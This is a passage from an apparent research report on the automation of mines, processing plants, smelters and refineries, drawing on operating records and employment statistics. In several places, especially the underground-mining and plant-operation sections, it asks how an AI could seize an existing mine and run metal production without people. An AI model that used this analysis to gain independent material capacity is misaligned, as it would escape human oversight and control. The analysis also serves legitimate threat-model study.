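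The gap matters less if the machine can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 97 percent of the time. They are not fully independent, since a rock that the sensors miss the first time may stay hidden, but better cameras or a change of position could help. Scale is the larger uncertainty, because the 700-tonne shovel at Heidaigou weighs about 60 times as much as the test machine, and a mistake with it could wreck a truck.

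Economics has also slowed the automation of excavators. One excavator loads several trucks, so automating it saves fewer wages than automating the trucks. If the automated excavator is slower than a human operator, all those trucks wait. The operator also has to keep ore and waste apart, and a mistake sends barren rock to the mill or ore to the dump. Caterpillar's *Scalable solutions from the leader in mining automation* describes driverless truck fleets as available now and automated digging and loading as a future development. An AI with no wages to pay might accept slow digging, so the lack of commercial automated excavators does not show that the task is beyond current software.

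In many underground mines, loaders tip ore onto steel grates above a shaft, and a hydraulic hammer breaks any rock too big to fit through. According to *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026), one person looks after several of these hammers remotely but can operate only one at a time. If large rocks cover a grate completely, the loaders cannot tip there, which is a real case of the jammed crusher in the earlier example.

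### Underground loaders

Load-haul-dump units are the most widely automated underground machines. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues count more than 50 mines that have installed semi-automated loaders since 2006. As with excavators, a person still fills the bucket, in this case by remote control from a control room. The operator then switches the loader to autonomous mode, and it drives to the dumping point, tips out the ore and comes back to the next loading point the operator has chosen.

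*Scaling Automation Without the Big-Bang* (Wimal, 2026) gives a newer and larger figure of more than 130 mines using AutoMine, a system made by Wimal's employer, the Swedish company Sandvik. These mines cannot all count as autonomous, because AutoMine ranges from basic remote control to fleets in which software assigns the work. Wimal also cites a 20 percent rise in productivity at an Australian mine where software replaced the human dispatcher, but gives no details of how the loaders there fill their buckets.

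Remote operators load less into each bucket than drivers do, but production still rises overall because the loaders keep working while people are out of the tunnels for blasting or shift changes. The operators cannot feel a rough road and sometimes let the loaders go too fast, which leads to more unplanned maintenance.

Northparkes, a copper and gold mine in New South Wales, uses block caving. Workers undercut a large body of ore so that it collapses under its own weight, and loaders collect the broken ore from fixed openings below, called draw points. This layout suits automation because the loaders can drive the same routes for years.

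Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that one person at Northparkes could control four loaders but found it too tiring, and that three was the best number. With three operators on a shift, that makes about nine loaders. The three operators do not include the mechanics, electricians and everybody who maintained the tunnels. The mine closed off any section where driverless loaders were running, which made access difficult for those crews and affected nearly every other job underground.

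The early setbacks were mostly small. Operators steered loaders into the walls of the draw points until the designers used the machines' laser scanners to warn the operators and apply the brakes. Wheels spun and wore out unnoticed, so the designers added a sensor. The system produced so many unimportant alarms that an operator once failed to react to a critical one. Dust on the cameras and scanners made the automation fail. The crews found a way to tip water over the lenses while the designers were still considering a cleaning device. Better engineering can prevent each of these problems, but somebody first had to notice it and work out a remedy.

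Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say that some mines abandoned automated loaders and others needed several attempts, typically because production dropped during the changeover. Older tunnels are another obstacle. Wimal lists their width, the number of passing places and the position of the ore shafts among the things a mine must review before it automates. Automation is harder in mines that cannot separate driverless loaders from other traffic, because the main tunnel is often the only way in and has few places to pass. *Evaluation of Coordination Strategies for Underground Automated Vehicle Fleets in Mixed Traffic* (2025) examines how software might schedule driverless vehicles around human drivers there. As with trucks, removing the human drivers would simplify the scheduling.

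Automating the loaders also does not stop rock and water from rushing into a mine. In September 2025, about 800,000 tonnes of wet material rushed through several levels of the Grasberg block cave in Indonesia and killed seven people. The loaders there were automated, according to Wimal, but the deaths show that people were still doing other work underground. The company suspended production, and Wimal cites a forecast that Grasberg's output would be 35 percent lower in 2026. If no people had worked in the mine, machines would still have had to clear and rebuild the tunnels before it could produce again.

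### Making tunnels and keeping them open

Loaders need tunnels, and miners extend most tunnels a few metres at a time. A rig with several arms drills holes into the rock face, a crew fills them with explosives and sets these off, fans clear the fumes and a loader removes the rubble. The crew then knocks down loose rock and secures the roof before anyone drills again.

Modern rigs can drill the pattern of holes automatically, but an operator usually sets up the machine and frees stuck drill rods. Robots that find their own drilling sites in tunnels without power or a network are still at the research stage. In *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025), one robot maps the tunnels and looks for ore, and a second carries a small drilling robot to the chosen site, where it braces itself against the rock. Rigs that drill the vertical shafts between levels without an operator are a future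 prospect, according to Mining Weekly's *Proudly South African drill rigs without human intervention are on the way* (2026).

Charging the face, which means loading explosives into the drilled holes, is dangerous because the newly exposed rock has no support yet. The engineering company ABB and the Swedish mining companies Boliden and LKAB have tested a robot that detects the holes and inserts the explosives. The tests succeeded, but a later agreement between ABB and LKAB still lists automated charging among "possible new developments". At the Kittilä gold mine in Finland, a machine called Avatel lets one person charge the face from an enclosed cabin and set off the explosives wirelessly, according to Global Mining Review's *Orica and Epiroc fire world's first semi-automated, wireless development blast*. Avatel protects workers, but each machine still needs an operator.

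Miners secure the roof by drilling holes into it, fixing steel bolts in them and often adding wire mesh or sprayed concrete. Machines do the heavy work, controlled by an operator in a cab or with a remote control. The work is hard to automate fully because the rock surface is uneven, the mesh is large and springy, and somebody has to judge which ground needs extra support. A mine without people could tolerate more small rockfalls, but a rockfall that blocked a main tunnel would cut off every machine beyond it.

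Sensors can start and stop fans and pumps without anybody present, so ventilation and pumping are easy to run automatically, but extending them is hard. Mines ventilate mainly to give people air to breathe and to dilute diesel exhaust, blasting fumes and gas. An unattended mine with battery-powered machines could therefore operate with much less air, except where methane or heat builds up. It would still need pumping, because groundwater keeps flowing in and floods the mine if the pumps fail.

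ABB calls charging one of the few manual processes left in mining, but workers also have to install new ventilation, piping and electrics as the tunnels advance. Thomas, in *Automation and FIFO*, says machines will not take over this work for some time. It involves climbing, lifting and connecting parts in a space that is never quite the same, and the amount of work grows as the tunnels get longer.

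### Longwall coal mining

Longwall mining is the most continuous form of underground extraction. A cutting machine called a shearer runs back and forth along a wall of coal that may be several hundred metres long, and the cut coal falls onto a conveyor. A row of hydraulic supports holds up the roof above the machines. After each cut, the supports move forward and the roof behind them collapses. These steps repeat in a fixed order along a straight line, and no vehicle has to navigate.

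In Australia, software steers the shearer and plots its position in three dimensions. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that this has moved two miners from the coal face to a control room on the surface, while most of the crew remain underground in less hazardous places. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that developed the technology, estimates that automated guidance has raised productivity by 5 to 10 percent. The miners alternate between the surface and the face, which maintains their practical skills. They told the researchers that they wanted more camera views and sometimes had difficulty talking to the crew below.

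Chinese coal companies speak of "unmanned" faces. The term generally means that nobody operates the machines by hand at the face, though workers may still patrol it to look for faults. Counts of such faces therefore measure how many people have left the most dangerous spot. They leave out the crews who drive the tunnels on either side of the coal, extend the conveyors and do repairs.

A longwall also needs suitable geology, and works well in a flat, thick and unbroken seam. Where a fault shifts the coal up or down, the shearer runs into rock and people have to decide how to get through. When a block of coal is finished, a crew spends several weeks taking the whole installation apart, including supports that weigh tens of tonnes each, and rebuilding it elsewhere. Steady running between moves is therefore a poor guide to how long a longwall could operate without people.

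### Dissolving the metal in place

In-situ leaching extracts metal without digging up the ore. Operators drill wells into the ore and pump down a liquid, usually dilute acid or a carbonate solution with added oxygen, which dissolves the metal as it seeps through the rock. Other wells bring the liquid back to the surface. For uranium, a plant there passes the liquid through resin beads that capture the metal, then pumps it down again.

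More than half of the world's newly mined uranium comes from in-situ leaching, which dissolves the metal underground and pumps the solution to the surface. Most of this uranium comes from Kazakhstan, where it lies in porous sandstone below the water table, between layers that keep the liquid from escaping. Most metal ores lie in solid rock that liquid cannot penetrate, and some minerals dissolve too slowly. A few copper projects use the method on ore that acid can dissolve, but it cannot replace ordinary mining for the copper sulphides that supply most of the world's copper.

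The remaining labour suits machines fairly well. Without a pit, trucks, explosives or tunnels, the daily work is controlling pumps and valves and checking the chemistry. But wells clog, pumps burn out and the ore around each group of wells runs out after some years, so crews keep drilling new wells and laying pipes to them. The plant also uses up acid and resin. An AI could probably get uranium with far less physical labour than the same value of copper, though uranium is useful only for power, not for building hardware.

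### How far the results carry over

The table combines this evidence. Its ratings of remaining labour are rough judgements of how much work people or robots would still have to do at an unattended mine, excluding repairs to the machines.

| Task | Deployment in 2025 and 2026 | Remaining labour |
|---|---|---|
| Surface drilling | Regular use, up to 426 rigs | Low: help with difficult holes, supplies |
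| Surface charging | Trials and a few commercial machines | High: most steps |
| Digging and loading in pits | Mostly manned, some remote operation | High: filling every bucket |
| Breaking oversized rock | Remote operation | Medium: one person per working hammer |
| Underground loading | Regular use at many mines | Medium: filling buckets, clearing faults |
| Tunnel drilling | Partly automatic rigs | Medium: set-up and stuck rods |
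| Tunnel charging | Tests and one-person machines | High: all but the heaviest work |
| Roof and wall support | Mechanised, with an operator | High: placing bolts and mesh |
| Ventilation and pumping | Automatic once installed | Low to run, high to extend |
| Longwall coal mining | Regular use, with crews underground | Medium: patrols, faults, moves |
| In-situ leaching | Regular use for uranium | Low to medium: new wells, pipes |

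Nearly all the successes come from large and regular deposits. Joe Farrugia, then a vice-president at Atlas Copco, told Mining Monthly that full automation underground is mainly for large block caves. In mines that extract ore from separate stopes, he thought machines need only assist their drivers. In some rich, narrow veins, miners with hand-held drills are still the cheapest option. Li Binghao, who leads a mining technology laboratory at the University of New South Wales, told Evans that underground mines are likely to stay semi-autonomous for the foreseeable future because the mines are complex and the technology is limited.

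Small mines also have more trouble recovering the cost of automation, as with driverless trucks, but an AI might not care about that. It would still face the physical difficulty of mining narrow veins. They bend and split, so the tunnels have to follow them, the machines have to be small, and each blast needs a new plan.

An AI could avoid difficult deposits, at least for metals such as copper and iron that occur in very large ore bodies. Block caves are the easiest underground mines to run without people, and taking over a working one would give the AI years of ore from tunnels that people had already dug. Opening a new one would be much harder, because it requires excavating and securing many kilometres of tunnel before the first ore reaches a draw point. That takes a great deal of human work, since it includes charging blast holes, supporting the roof and installing services, the tasks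 that machines do least.

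## Operating records of processing plants, smelters and refineries

A processing plant is easier to automate than a mine because its machines stay in one place. Conveyors, pumps and pipes carry the ore from step to step, and plants have had automatic controllers for decades. At a few plants, AI now chooses the settings too. But operators still step in constantly, and people do much of the work on the plant floor with hoses, shovels and sample buckets.

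### How software controls a concentrator

At Sossego, a copper plant in Brazil owned by the mining company Vale, three feeders draw ore from a pile into a rotating mill. Screens then separate the fine material, which moves on, from the coarse pieces, which go through a crusher and back into the mill.

The mill grinds best at a particular load. If it is too full, the extra ore cushions the blows, and if it is too empty, the ore gets too little grinding. *Specific energy reduction in a semi-autogenous grinding mill circuit* (Pinto, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports that an operator used to choose the feed rate, mainly to maximise tonnage, and reacted to the load only when it strayed far enough to threaten production or the equipment. Now one controller compares the load with its target and sets the feed rate. A second, linked controller adjusts the speed of the feeders to deliver that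 rate, because wet and dry ore flow differently at the same speed. The software also corrects the feed in advance when the crusher sends back more coarse rock.

Both controllers use a version of a formula that is standard throughout industry:

correction = K × (error + accumulated error / T)

The error is the gap between the target and the measurement. Engineers tune the constants K and T to the plant. Because the controller also responds to the accumulated error, it keeps correcting even a small gap if it persists. The controller uses no AI, and engineers need only a rough model of the mill to tune it. At Sossego, the load begins to respond 47 seconds after a change in the feed rate and takes about five more minutes to settle.

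Automatic control does not always work well. At an iron ore plant of the Brazilian company Mineração Usiminas, ground ore flows into a tank and is pumped to hydrocyclones, cones that spin the slurry to separate fine grains from coarse ones. *Performance Assessments of an Advanced Control System* (2025) describes two controllers there with conflicting targets. One added water to keep the tank 80 percent full, while the other ran the pumps to keep it 20 percent full, so the pumps always ran at full speed. The replacement system predicts how the circuit will respond and coordinates the feed, the water and the pumps. It also calculates from the mill's power use when to add steel grinding balls.

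Flotation is harder to control because its result is hard to measure promptly. A large concentrator can have 100 flotation tanks, called cells. According to *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025), controllers mainly manage the speed and depth of the froth and the flow of air, and cameras can estimate the froth's speed, colour, texture and bubble size. The quantity that matters is how much metal ends up in the concentrate and how much in the waste, which none of these measurements gives. Many plants learn it from laboratory samples, typically one to two hours late, according to *Cross-Modal Interaction Fusion-Based Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Method for Industrial Froth Flotation Concentrate Grade*. If the ore changes in the meantime, the plant may lose metal for an hour or more before anyone knows.

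Researchers have tried to close this gap by training AI to predict the metal content from pictures of the froth. Akishev, Podvalov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Flotation Sensing*, reviewed 98 studies of flotation measurement and concluded that accurate predictions are not enough to make a model a reliable instrument. Many studies leave out what happens when the lens gets dirty, the light changes or a different ore arrives. Some may also overstate their accuracy because they train and test on frames from the same stretch of video. An unattended plant would need a model that can detect when its readings are unreliable.

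After flotation, thickeners let the solids settle so that the plant can reuse the water, and pumps send the waste to a dam or filters. The table shows a typical division of the work, though plants differ.

| Step | Software measures | Software adjusts | People still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing | Ore level, motor power | Feeder speed | Clear jams, remove scrap metal |
| Grinding | Mill load, slurry density, pressure | Feed, water, pump speed | Restock steel balls, unblock pipes |
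| Flotation | Froth speed and depth, air flow | Air, froth depth, chemical doses | Check the froth, choose targets, mix chemicals |
| Thickening | Slurry density, motor load | Pump speed, settling chemicals | Free stuck machinery, clean instruments |
| Waste disposal | Flow, pressure | Pumps, valves | Move pipes, inspect and raise the dam |

### What better control has achieved

Two of the four cases below come from research papers and two from companies' own accounts.

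| Plant | What changed | Comparison | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sossego, copper | Software took over the feed rate from an operator | Three-month trial | 5.84% less energy per tonne, 1.90% more output | Published study |
| Usiminas, iron ore | Predictive control replaced basic controllers | System on and off in alternate weeks over 67 days | 541 to 571 tonnes an hour | Published study |
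| Bagdad, copper | Operators began to follow AI recommendations | Before and after | 5% more copper | Company and consultancy |
| Dugald River, zinc | AI began to choose and apply settings | Before and after | Cost recovered in under three months | Company and supplier |

The Usiminas test has the best design because it alternated the two control systems by week, which spread changes in the ore over both. But its result reflects favourable conditions, since the researchers excluded 13 days, mostly because of planned maintenance and unsuitable ore, and then kept only periods of steady running. The gain of 30 tonnes an hour, or 5.5 percent, applies only to periods when no limit, such as a nearly full tank, restricted the controller, according to *Performance Assessments of an Advanced Control System*. The Sossego study compared manual and automatic control on the same day with similar ore,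 but Vale's own research institute took part in it.

At Bagdad, an Arizona mine owned by the American company Freeport, a small team spent about six months training a model to recommend changes that would let the mill process more ore. The consultancy McKinsey reports that in one quarter the site processed 10 percent more ore than in the quarter before and recovered one percentage point more of the copper. Without a parallel test, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from easier ore or fewer breakdowns.

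The controller at Dugald River, an Australian zinc mine owned by MMG, goes further by applying the settings itself. It combines a physical model of flotation with neural networks that adapt to the plant, according to *AI breakthrough in mineral processing* by Hatch, the engineering company that built it. At short intervals it selects the settings that should earn the most from the concentrate. *MMG Dugald River AI boosts zinc recovery & profits* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the system has completed a year of operation and that operators remain involved in decisions.

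MMG says recovery has improved, but it gave no figure for the improvement when it announced the payback period. The gain is probably small, because the main flotation stages already recovered about 96 percent of the zinc. Hatch attributes 5 to 20 percent of the metal losses in such plants to poorly chosen settings. With a loss of 4 percent, correcting those settings would raise zinc recovery by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, which can still be worth a lot of money.

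Commercial interest in AI is growing quickly. Lazenby reported in *Mining Forum* in September 2026 that 15 of 19 large mining companies followed by McKinsey had announced financial gains from AI, up from four. The count includes companies whether or not anyone's job changed. Research on control has been slower. *AI-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty for Mineral Processing Operations* (2025) reports that, as of December 2025, studies of AI in mineral processing had dealt almost entirely with prediction, and few had tried systems that learn to control a plant by acting on it. The paper tests its own method on a simulated flotation cell.

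Gains of this size would matter little to an AI that needed metal but did not need to make a profit. A plant that recovered 80 percent of its copper, where a well-run one recovers 90, would need only 12.5 percent more ore for the same output, so crude settings would be enough as long as the slurry kept flowing.

### How few people control the process

A single control room can run a very large plant. At Boliden's Garpenberg mine in Sweden, four operators monitor everything on one system, according to Mining Magazine. ABB's *System 800xA for world's most advanced and integrated Boliden Garpenberg mine* says the system covers the crushers, conveyors, pumping stations, ore hoists and the whole concentrator. ABB's *Integrated Remote Operations Centers (IROC) and central control rooms in mining* describes centres that control several mines, mills and smelters from kilometres away. As with trucks,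 the operators move off site but the field crews stay.

Those crews are the larger group. A job advertisement for another Boliden concentrator, the Boliden Area Mill, lists 45 process operators and 6 supervisors in the production department. Covering one post day and night takes about five people once weekends and holidays are included, so 45 operators would fill nine posts at a time. Even if four of the nine worked in a control room, as at Garpenberg, five would be out in the plant. For a concentrator alone, one or two in the control room seems more likely. Mechanics, electricians and laboratory staff usually belong to other departments and would add to the total.

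| Group | Boliden Area Mill | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Control room | 1 to 4 at a time | Estimate, with Garpenberg as the upper limit |
| Field operators | 5 to 8 at a time | The rest of the nine posts |
| Laboratory | Outside the 45 | Assumed separate department |
| Maintenance | Outside the 45 | Assumed separate department |

So if AI took over every decision in the control room, it would replace at least a tenth but less than half of the operators on shift, and none of the mechanics. AI is best suited to control-room work, because that work consists of reading screens and changing settings. Some of the work's present difficulties would disappear, since software can read the instruments directly. *The control room operator* (Li, McKee and colleagues, 2011) found that poor alarms and screens contributed to operators' failures at two types of Australian processing plant.

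### Automated laboratories

Laboratories suit automation because every sample goes through the same steps. In an automated laboratory, a conveyor or an air tube delivers the sample, and a robot arm moves it through a dryer, a grinder and a press. An X-ray instrument then measures which elements it contains. Suppliers have sold such laboratories for years, particularly to iron ore producers, which test large numbers of similar samples.

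Collecting samples is often less automated than analysing them. At Usiminas, automatic samplers collect the ground product, but workers sample the fresh ore by hand. Some plants replace laboratory tests with analysers that test the slurry every few minutes. Akishev and colleagues note that these need their own sampling and calibration equipment. The pipes that feed them can clog, and a clogged analyser may keep reporting an old value as new, so someone still has to clean the equipment and check it against samples of known composition. An AI could test less often, but without any tests it would not notice when an ore needed different chemicals.

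### Smelters

Smelting leaves much less room for error because the metal is molten. Workers let out slag or metal by opening a taphole in the furnace wall, usually by burning through the blockage with a lance, a steel pipe that blows oxygen. They then plug the hole with clay. In 2022, people still operated the tapping equipment, in some cases remotely, at nearly all furnaces for metals other than iron.

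An exception was a robot that MIRS, a Chilean company, installed at the Chuquicamata copper smelter in Chile. It took over the dangerous part of a job that had needed two people beside the furnace. An operator outside a fence started the sequence, and the robot pushed a lance into the furnace's tap hole, slowing down or circling when it met resistance. When the operator told it that slag was flowing, the robot took a sample. When the operator judged that the ladle was full enough, the robot plugged the hole with clay that the operator had loaded.

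MIRS measured the robot's availability at about 96 percent over 256 eight-hour shifts, equal to 85 days of continuous work. The robot worked from 2007 to 2011 and returned after an upgrade in January 2021. Soon afterwards, solid material built up inside the furnace, and opening the taphole required longer lances than the robot could handle. Codelco, the state company that owns the smelter, removed the robot to make room for repairs. It stressed that the robot was not at fault, but people still had to take over when the furnace was in trouble.

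The robot also tapped only slag, and robotic tapping of copper is at an earlier stage. At BHP's Olympic Dam smelter in Australia, copper solidifies around the taphole. *Robotic Application to Olympic Dam Tapping Practices* (Hill, Madariaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to have a robot remove it. The team scanned the hot deposit in three dimensions and made a clay copy to program the robot's movements. The next step was a laboratory test on real solidified copper, and the eventual goal was to use the robot on a live furnace.

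Converters, the vessels that turn matte into blister copper, need cleaning too. Slag collects around the mouth and has to come off several times a day while the converter is still hot, according to Brokk's *Copper Industry*. Brokk's machines routinely do this and also tear out the worn brick lining, but each one needs an operator because it is remote-controlled.

### Refineries

Refining is the most regular of these processes. Cranes lower the copper slabs and metal plates into the electrolysis tanks and later lift out the plates, now coated with pure copper. A stripping machine washes each plate, bends it to loosen the copper, prises the sheets off and stacks them. *Tankhouse Material Handling at Heding Copper 620,000 tpa Copper Electrorefinery* (2025) describes a Chinese plant that combines cranes, machines that prepare the slabs and stripping machines. Running continuously at 620,000 tonnes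 a year, the plant would produce more than 400 cathodes an hour if each weighed 170 kilograms.

Metso's *Robotic Split Strip* reports that more than 300 stripping machines have been delivered over 40 years, from semi-manual ones that handle 30 to 40 cathodes an hour to machines that handle 700. This total is cumulative, and the semi-manual machines still need a person to handle each cathode.

Sometimes the copper sticks to the plate. Glencore Technology explains that the rare problem cathode used to limit the speed of mechanical strippers, and that engineers can program robots to handle many shapes. Sticky plates are still hard to strip even for Metso's newest machine, according to Global Mining Review's *Metso launches Robotic Split Strip for optimised cathode stripping in copper operations*. But a machine can set a bad plate aside and carry on, so one failure need not stop the refinery.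 Workers also look for short circuits, where copper has grown across to the neighbouring slab, and clean sludge out of the tanks. These tasks are dull and dirty, but they involve far less uncertainty than a blocked furnace.

### Could a plant run unattended?

None of the records above shows a concentrator or smelter running without any operator, which engineers call "lights-out" operation. Operators were on duty during the two longest runs, a year at Dugald River and 256 shifts at Chuquicamata, so these records do not show how long a plant can run before somebody has to touch a machine.

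The discarded days at Usiminas, nearly one in five, are a rough guide. An AI could postpone the planned maintenance but would still have to deal with unsuitable ore. Larger stockpiles would help, because blending the ore evens out its quality.

Blockages are harder to automate because someone has to clear them. At the Kamoto copper plant in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, feeders sometimes ran out of ore and interrupted the mills. Mipac's *Kamoto Copper Company (KCC) Process Plant Optimisation* describes new software to deal with this, and screens that track how much of the time each unit runs automatically. Software can switch to another feeder or slow the mill, but it cannot dig out wet ore stuck in a chute. Spills can also require manual work. At Usiminas, the controller restricts the water when the tank is more than 85 percent full, which helps prevent an overflow, but if a pipe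 bursts, someone has to replace it and wash away the slurry before it sets.

If a plant has 300 pumps, valves, feeders and instruments, and each needs attention once a year on average, a job comes up about every 29 hours. Spare equipment makes many of these jobs less urgent. Usiminas, for example, has two pumps for the same duty, so the mill can keep running after one fails. With enough duplicates, a concentrator might run unattended for days or even weeks. It would still run out of chemicals and steel balls, which trucks have to deliver and somebody has to unload, and its mills would eventually need new linings.

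An AI could also let a concentrator stop. Slurry settles and blocks the pipes unless the plant flushes them first, but a repair robot could slowly clear them and restart the plant. A smelter is harder to restart, because slag and metal solidify if the furnace cools. An AI with few robots would therefore do better with several smaller furnaces, so that one could freeze without halting all production.

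## Workforce statistics and what they show about maintenance

Employment statistics cover everyone in the industry, including the welders, electricians and surveyors who rarely appear in accounts of driverless trucks, while operating records cover particular machines and plants. The statistics show how much labour remains after automation, but a job title alone is not enough to tell whether a machine could do the job.

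### Who works in mining

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers and sorts their staff by occupation. In May 2023, American metal mines employed 42,530 people. The table groups them by type of work and has a separate row for electricians, whom the bureau classes as construction workers.

| Kind of work | Jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miners, machine operators, labourers and their supervisors | 17,920 | 42.1% |
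| Installation, maintenance and repair | 8,250 | 19.4% |
| Electricians | 1,110 | 2.6% |
| Plant operators, metalworkers and other production staff | 3,540 | 8.3% |
| Truck drivers and others who move materials | 2,110 | 5.0% |
| Engineers, scientists and technicians | 4,090 | 9.6% |
| Managers, office, business and computer staff | 4,740 | 11.1% |
| Security, cleaning, sales and other services | 710 | 1.7% |

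Only 1,160 of these people are classified as heavy truck drivers, which is probably an undercount. Employers have to fit every worker into a standard list of occupations, and they reported 6,980 operators of continuous mining machines, which normally cut coal and other soft minerals. Some of the workers reported as operators probably drive haul trucks or loaders.

Australia has the most driverless haul trucks outside China, and its mines still employ many tradespeople. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, counted 314,500 people working in mining, including oil and gas, in February 2026. The largest occupation was drillers, miners and shot firers (who set off explosives), followed by metal fitters and machinists. Electricians ranked fourth and truck drivers fifth, but their order means little because truck drivers were just ahead three months earlier.

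Both countries classify workers by their employer's industry, so their mining figures leave out many people who work at mines. A mechanic employed by an equipment dealer usually counts towards the dealer's industry, even if he spends every shift in a mine's workshop. The cooks and cleaners at a mining camp often work for a catering company, and the American list contains no cooks. Outsourcing can therefore look like automation, because it can shrink a mining company's payroll without reducing the amount of repair work. In February 2025 Rio Tinto cut about 120 of its own tradespeople in the Pilbara and gave their work to contractors, according to Mining Technology.

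A mine without people could drop the jobs that exist only to support other workers. In the American figures, personnel and payroll staff, trainers, safety specialists, cleaners, health workers and childcare workers number about 1,150, or 3 percent of the total. The share is higher at a remote Australian mine that flies in, houses and feeds its workers. But most people at a mine work on the rock, the machines or the plans, so removing the support staff would not bring a mine close to running unattended.

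### Maintenance as a share of jobs and of cost

About a fifth of the jobs in American metal mining are in maintenance, though the exact share depends on which occupations are counted. The bureau's maintenance group makes up 19.4 percent. Including electricians raises the share to 22 percent, and including welders, some of whom make new parts, raises it to nearly 23 percent. The largest maintenance trade is heavy mobile equipment repair, with 3,400 mechanics. Another 1,180 people repair industrial machinery, such as the crushers and pumps in a plant.

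These shares are fairly stable. In May 2021, maintenance staff and electricians together held 21.5 percent of the jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau combines three years of survey responses in each estimate, so the rise of half a percentage point by 2023 is too small to count as a trend. The United States has few driverless trucks compared with Australia, so its figures mostly describe mines before automation.

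Engineers commonly put maintenance at 30 to 50 percent of a mine's operating cost, often without defining either term. Operating cost normally excludes buying new machines, but some companies treat rebuilding an old truck as a repair and others treat it as an investment. The same work can therefore raise the maintenance share at one mine but not at another.

Maintenance makes up a larger share of operating cost than of jobs because of spending on parts, tyres, lubricants and outside workshops, not because of higher wages. Multiplying the number of jobs by average pay gives maintenance staff and electricians 21.5 percent of the American industry's wage bill, almost the same as their share of jobs. If a mine spends $100 million a year, including $30 million on wages, its maintenance staff would earn about $6.5 million. If parts and outside repairs cost another $30 million, maintenance would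 account for 36 percent of operating cost and 22 percent of jobs.

Maintenance's share of jobs indicates how much repair work an AI's robots would have to do at the mine. Its share of cost shows how heavily the mine depends on other industries, because even a perfect repair robot needs tyres, bearings and mill linings that are made elsewhere.

### Employment in the most automated region

Mining employment in Western Australia rose for the eighth year in a row in 2024, to a record 135,693 on-site full-time equivalents, according to the Western Australian Government's *WA resources sector powers ahead with record jobs growth*. Iron ore, the most automated part of the industry, accounted for 65,359 of them, about 4,500 more than the year before. Iron ore companies have used driverless machines longest in this state, so if the machines were reducing total mining employment, the effect should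 appear there first.

Employment has grown since then. The Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration's *Economic indicators* (2026) gives a record 141,531 full-time equivalents for the financial year 2025–26, including a record 67,678 in iron ore. The rise was less steady than it appears in the calendar-year figures, because the total fell from 134,871 in 2023–24 (Cook, *Record job growth in WA resources*, 2024) to 134,009 in 2024–25 (Western Australian Government, *WA's resources sector continues to shine amid challenges*).

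Driverless trucks are too few to pull these totals down. GlobalData counted 1,024 autonomous haul trucks in Australia in July 2025. At four to five drivers per truck, they would have needed 4,100 to 5,100 drivers. Iron ore employment grew enough in 2024 alone to offset the loss of those jobs. The totals are therefore compatible with automation that removes nearly all the driving jobs at a mine, and they are little evidence of how automation could affect the other jobs.

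Brereton, Franks and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring the social dimensions of autonomous and remote operation mining*, expected automation to eliminate about half the jobs inside an open pit, but thought the industry's growth would prevent a net loss of mining jobs. Haslam McKenzie (2023), in *Autonomous mining transforming the labour force*, called the net effect on employment negligible. Labour was so scarce that companies usually moved displaced operators to other work.

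Some of that work is in cities. Brereton and colleagues report that in 2012, Rio Tinto's operations centre in Perth had about 450 staff and BHP's had 340. These staff also scheduled trains and ran ports, so only some of them replaced drivers. The state's figures for on-site work probably exclude most of them, which makes the growth in those figures more striking. Former drivers have not always got the new jobs. According to studies and company statements that Haslam McKenzie cites, more than half of the control team for BHP's Jimblebar mine had operated heavy vehicles, but fewer than a tenth of the staff at BHP's Brisbane centre had come from the coal mines.

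Some forecasts of mining job losses may be out of date. Evans, writing in 2026, cites a projection that the number of truck drivers, welders and flame cutters in Australian mining will fall by more than 10 percent by 2028. Nearly the same words appear in Cisco's *How will the demand for mining workers evolve over the next decade?*, which looks ten years ahead to 2028 and so seems to date from about 2018. More recently, AusIMM, a professional body for mining engineers and metallurgists, projects in *The role of the resources sector in harnessing and developing STEM capability* (2026) that total Australian mining employment will grow by 8.6 percent in the ten years to 2035.

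Employers are still short of people who repair machines. Jobs and Skills Australia lists metal fitters and electricians among the large mining occupations with shortages, along with truck drivers and mining engineers. Mining companies also told AUSMASA, an Australian skills organisation for the mining and automotive industries, that they had trouble finding belt splicers, who join and mend conveyor belts. A shortage means that companies want more of these workers than they can hire at current wages. That gives companies a reason to try to automate the work, and it doesn't prove that automation is impossible.

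### Output per worker

A growing workforce could be compatible with rapid automation if output grew much faster than the workforce. Western Australia exported 303 million tonnes of iron ore in 2008, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Statistics Digest 2008*, and 697 million in 2014, according to its *Mineral and Petroleum Statistics Digest 2014*. The Western Australian Government's *WA's world-leading resources sector continues to drive economy* gives 889 million tonnes for 2025.

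The table shows these exports per person employed in all Australian mining, using the employment series from Jobs and Skills Australia and its 2026 update. This is a crude index because most of these people mine something other than iron ore, but it covers the periods before and after driverless trucks became common.

| Year | Iron ore exports, million tonnes | Jobs in Australian mining | Tonnes exported per job |
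|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 303 | 156,000 | 1,940 |
| 2014 | 697 | 244,000 | 2,860 |
| 2025 | 889 | about 313,000 | 2,840 |

The index rose by 47 percent between 2008 and 2014, when Australia had few driverless trucks, and then stayed flat while they spread. That does not mean the trucks saved no labour. Output per worker combines several changes, which we can separate by writing it as a product:

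output per worker = rock moved per production worker × product per tonne of rock × production workers' share of the workforce

Suppose automation lets each production worker move 30 percent more rock. Over the same years, the pit gets deeper, so each tonne of rock yields 10 percent less product, and new construction reduces production workers' share of the workforce by 15 percent. Output per worker then changes by a factor of 1.3 × 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.99, so the statistics would show no progress.

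Construction has had a large effect on mining employment. In 2014, iron ore exports rose 25 percent as new and expanded mines came into production, while average employment in Australian mining fell by about 3 percent, because companies needed fewer people to run those mines than to build them. In Western Australia, the lithium industry lost 1,500 full-time equivalent jobs in 2025–26, partly because construction had finished, according to the Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration.

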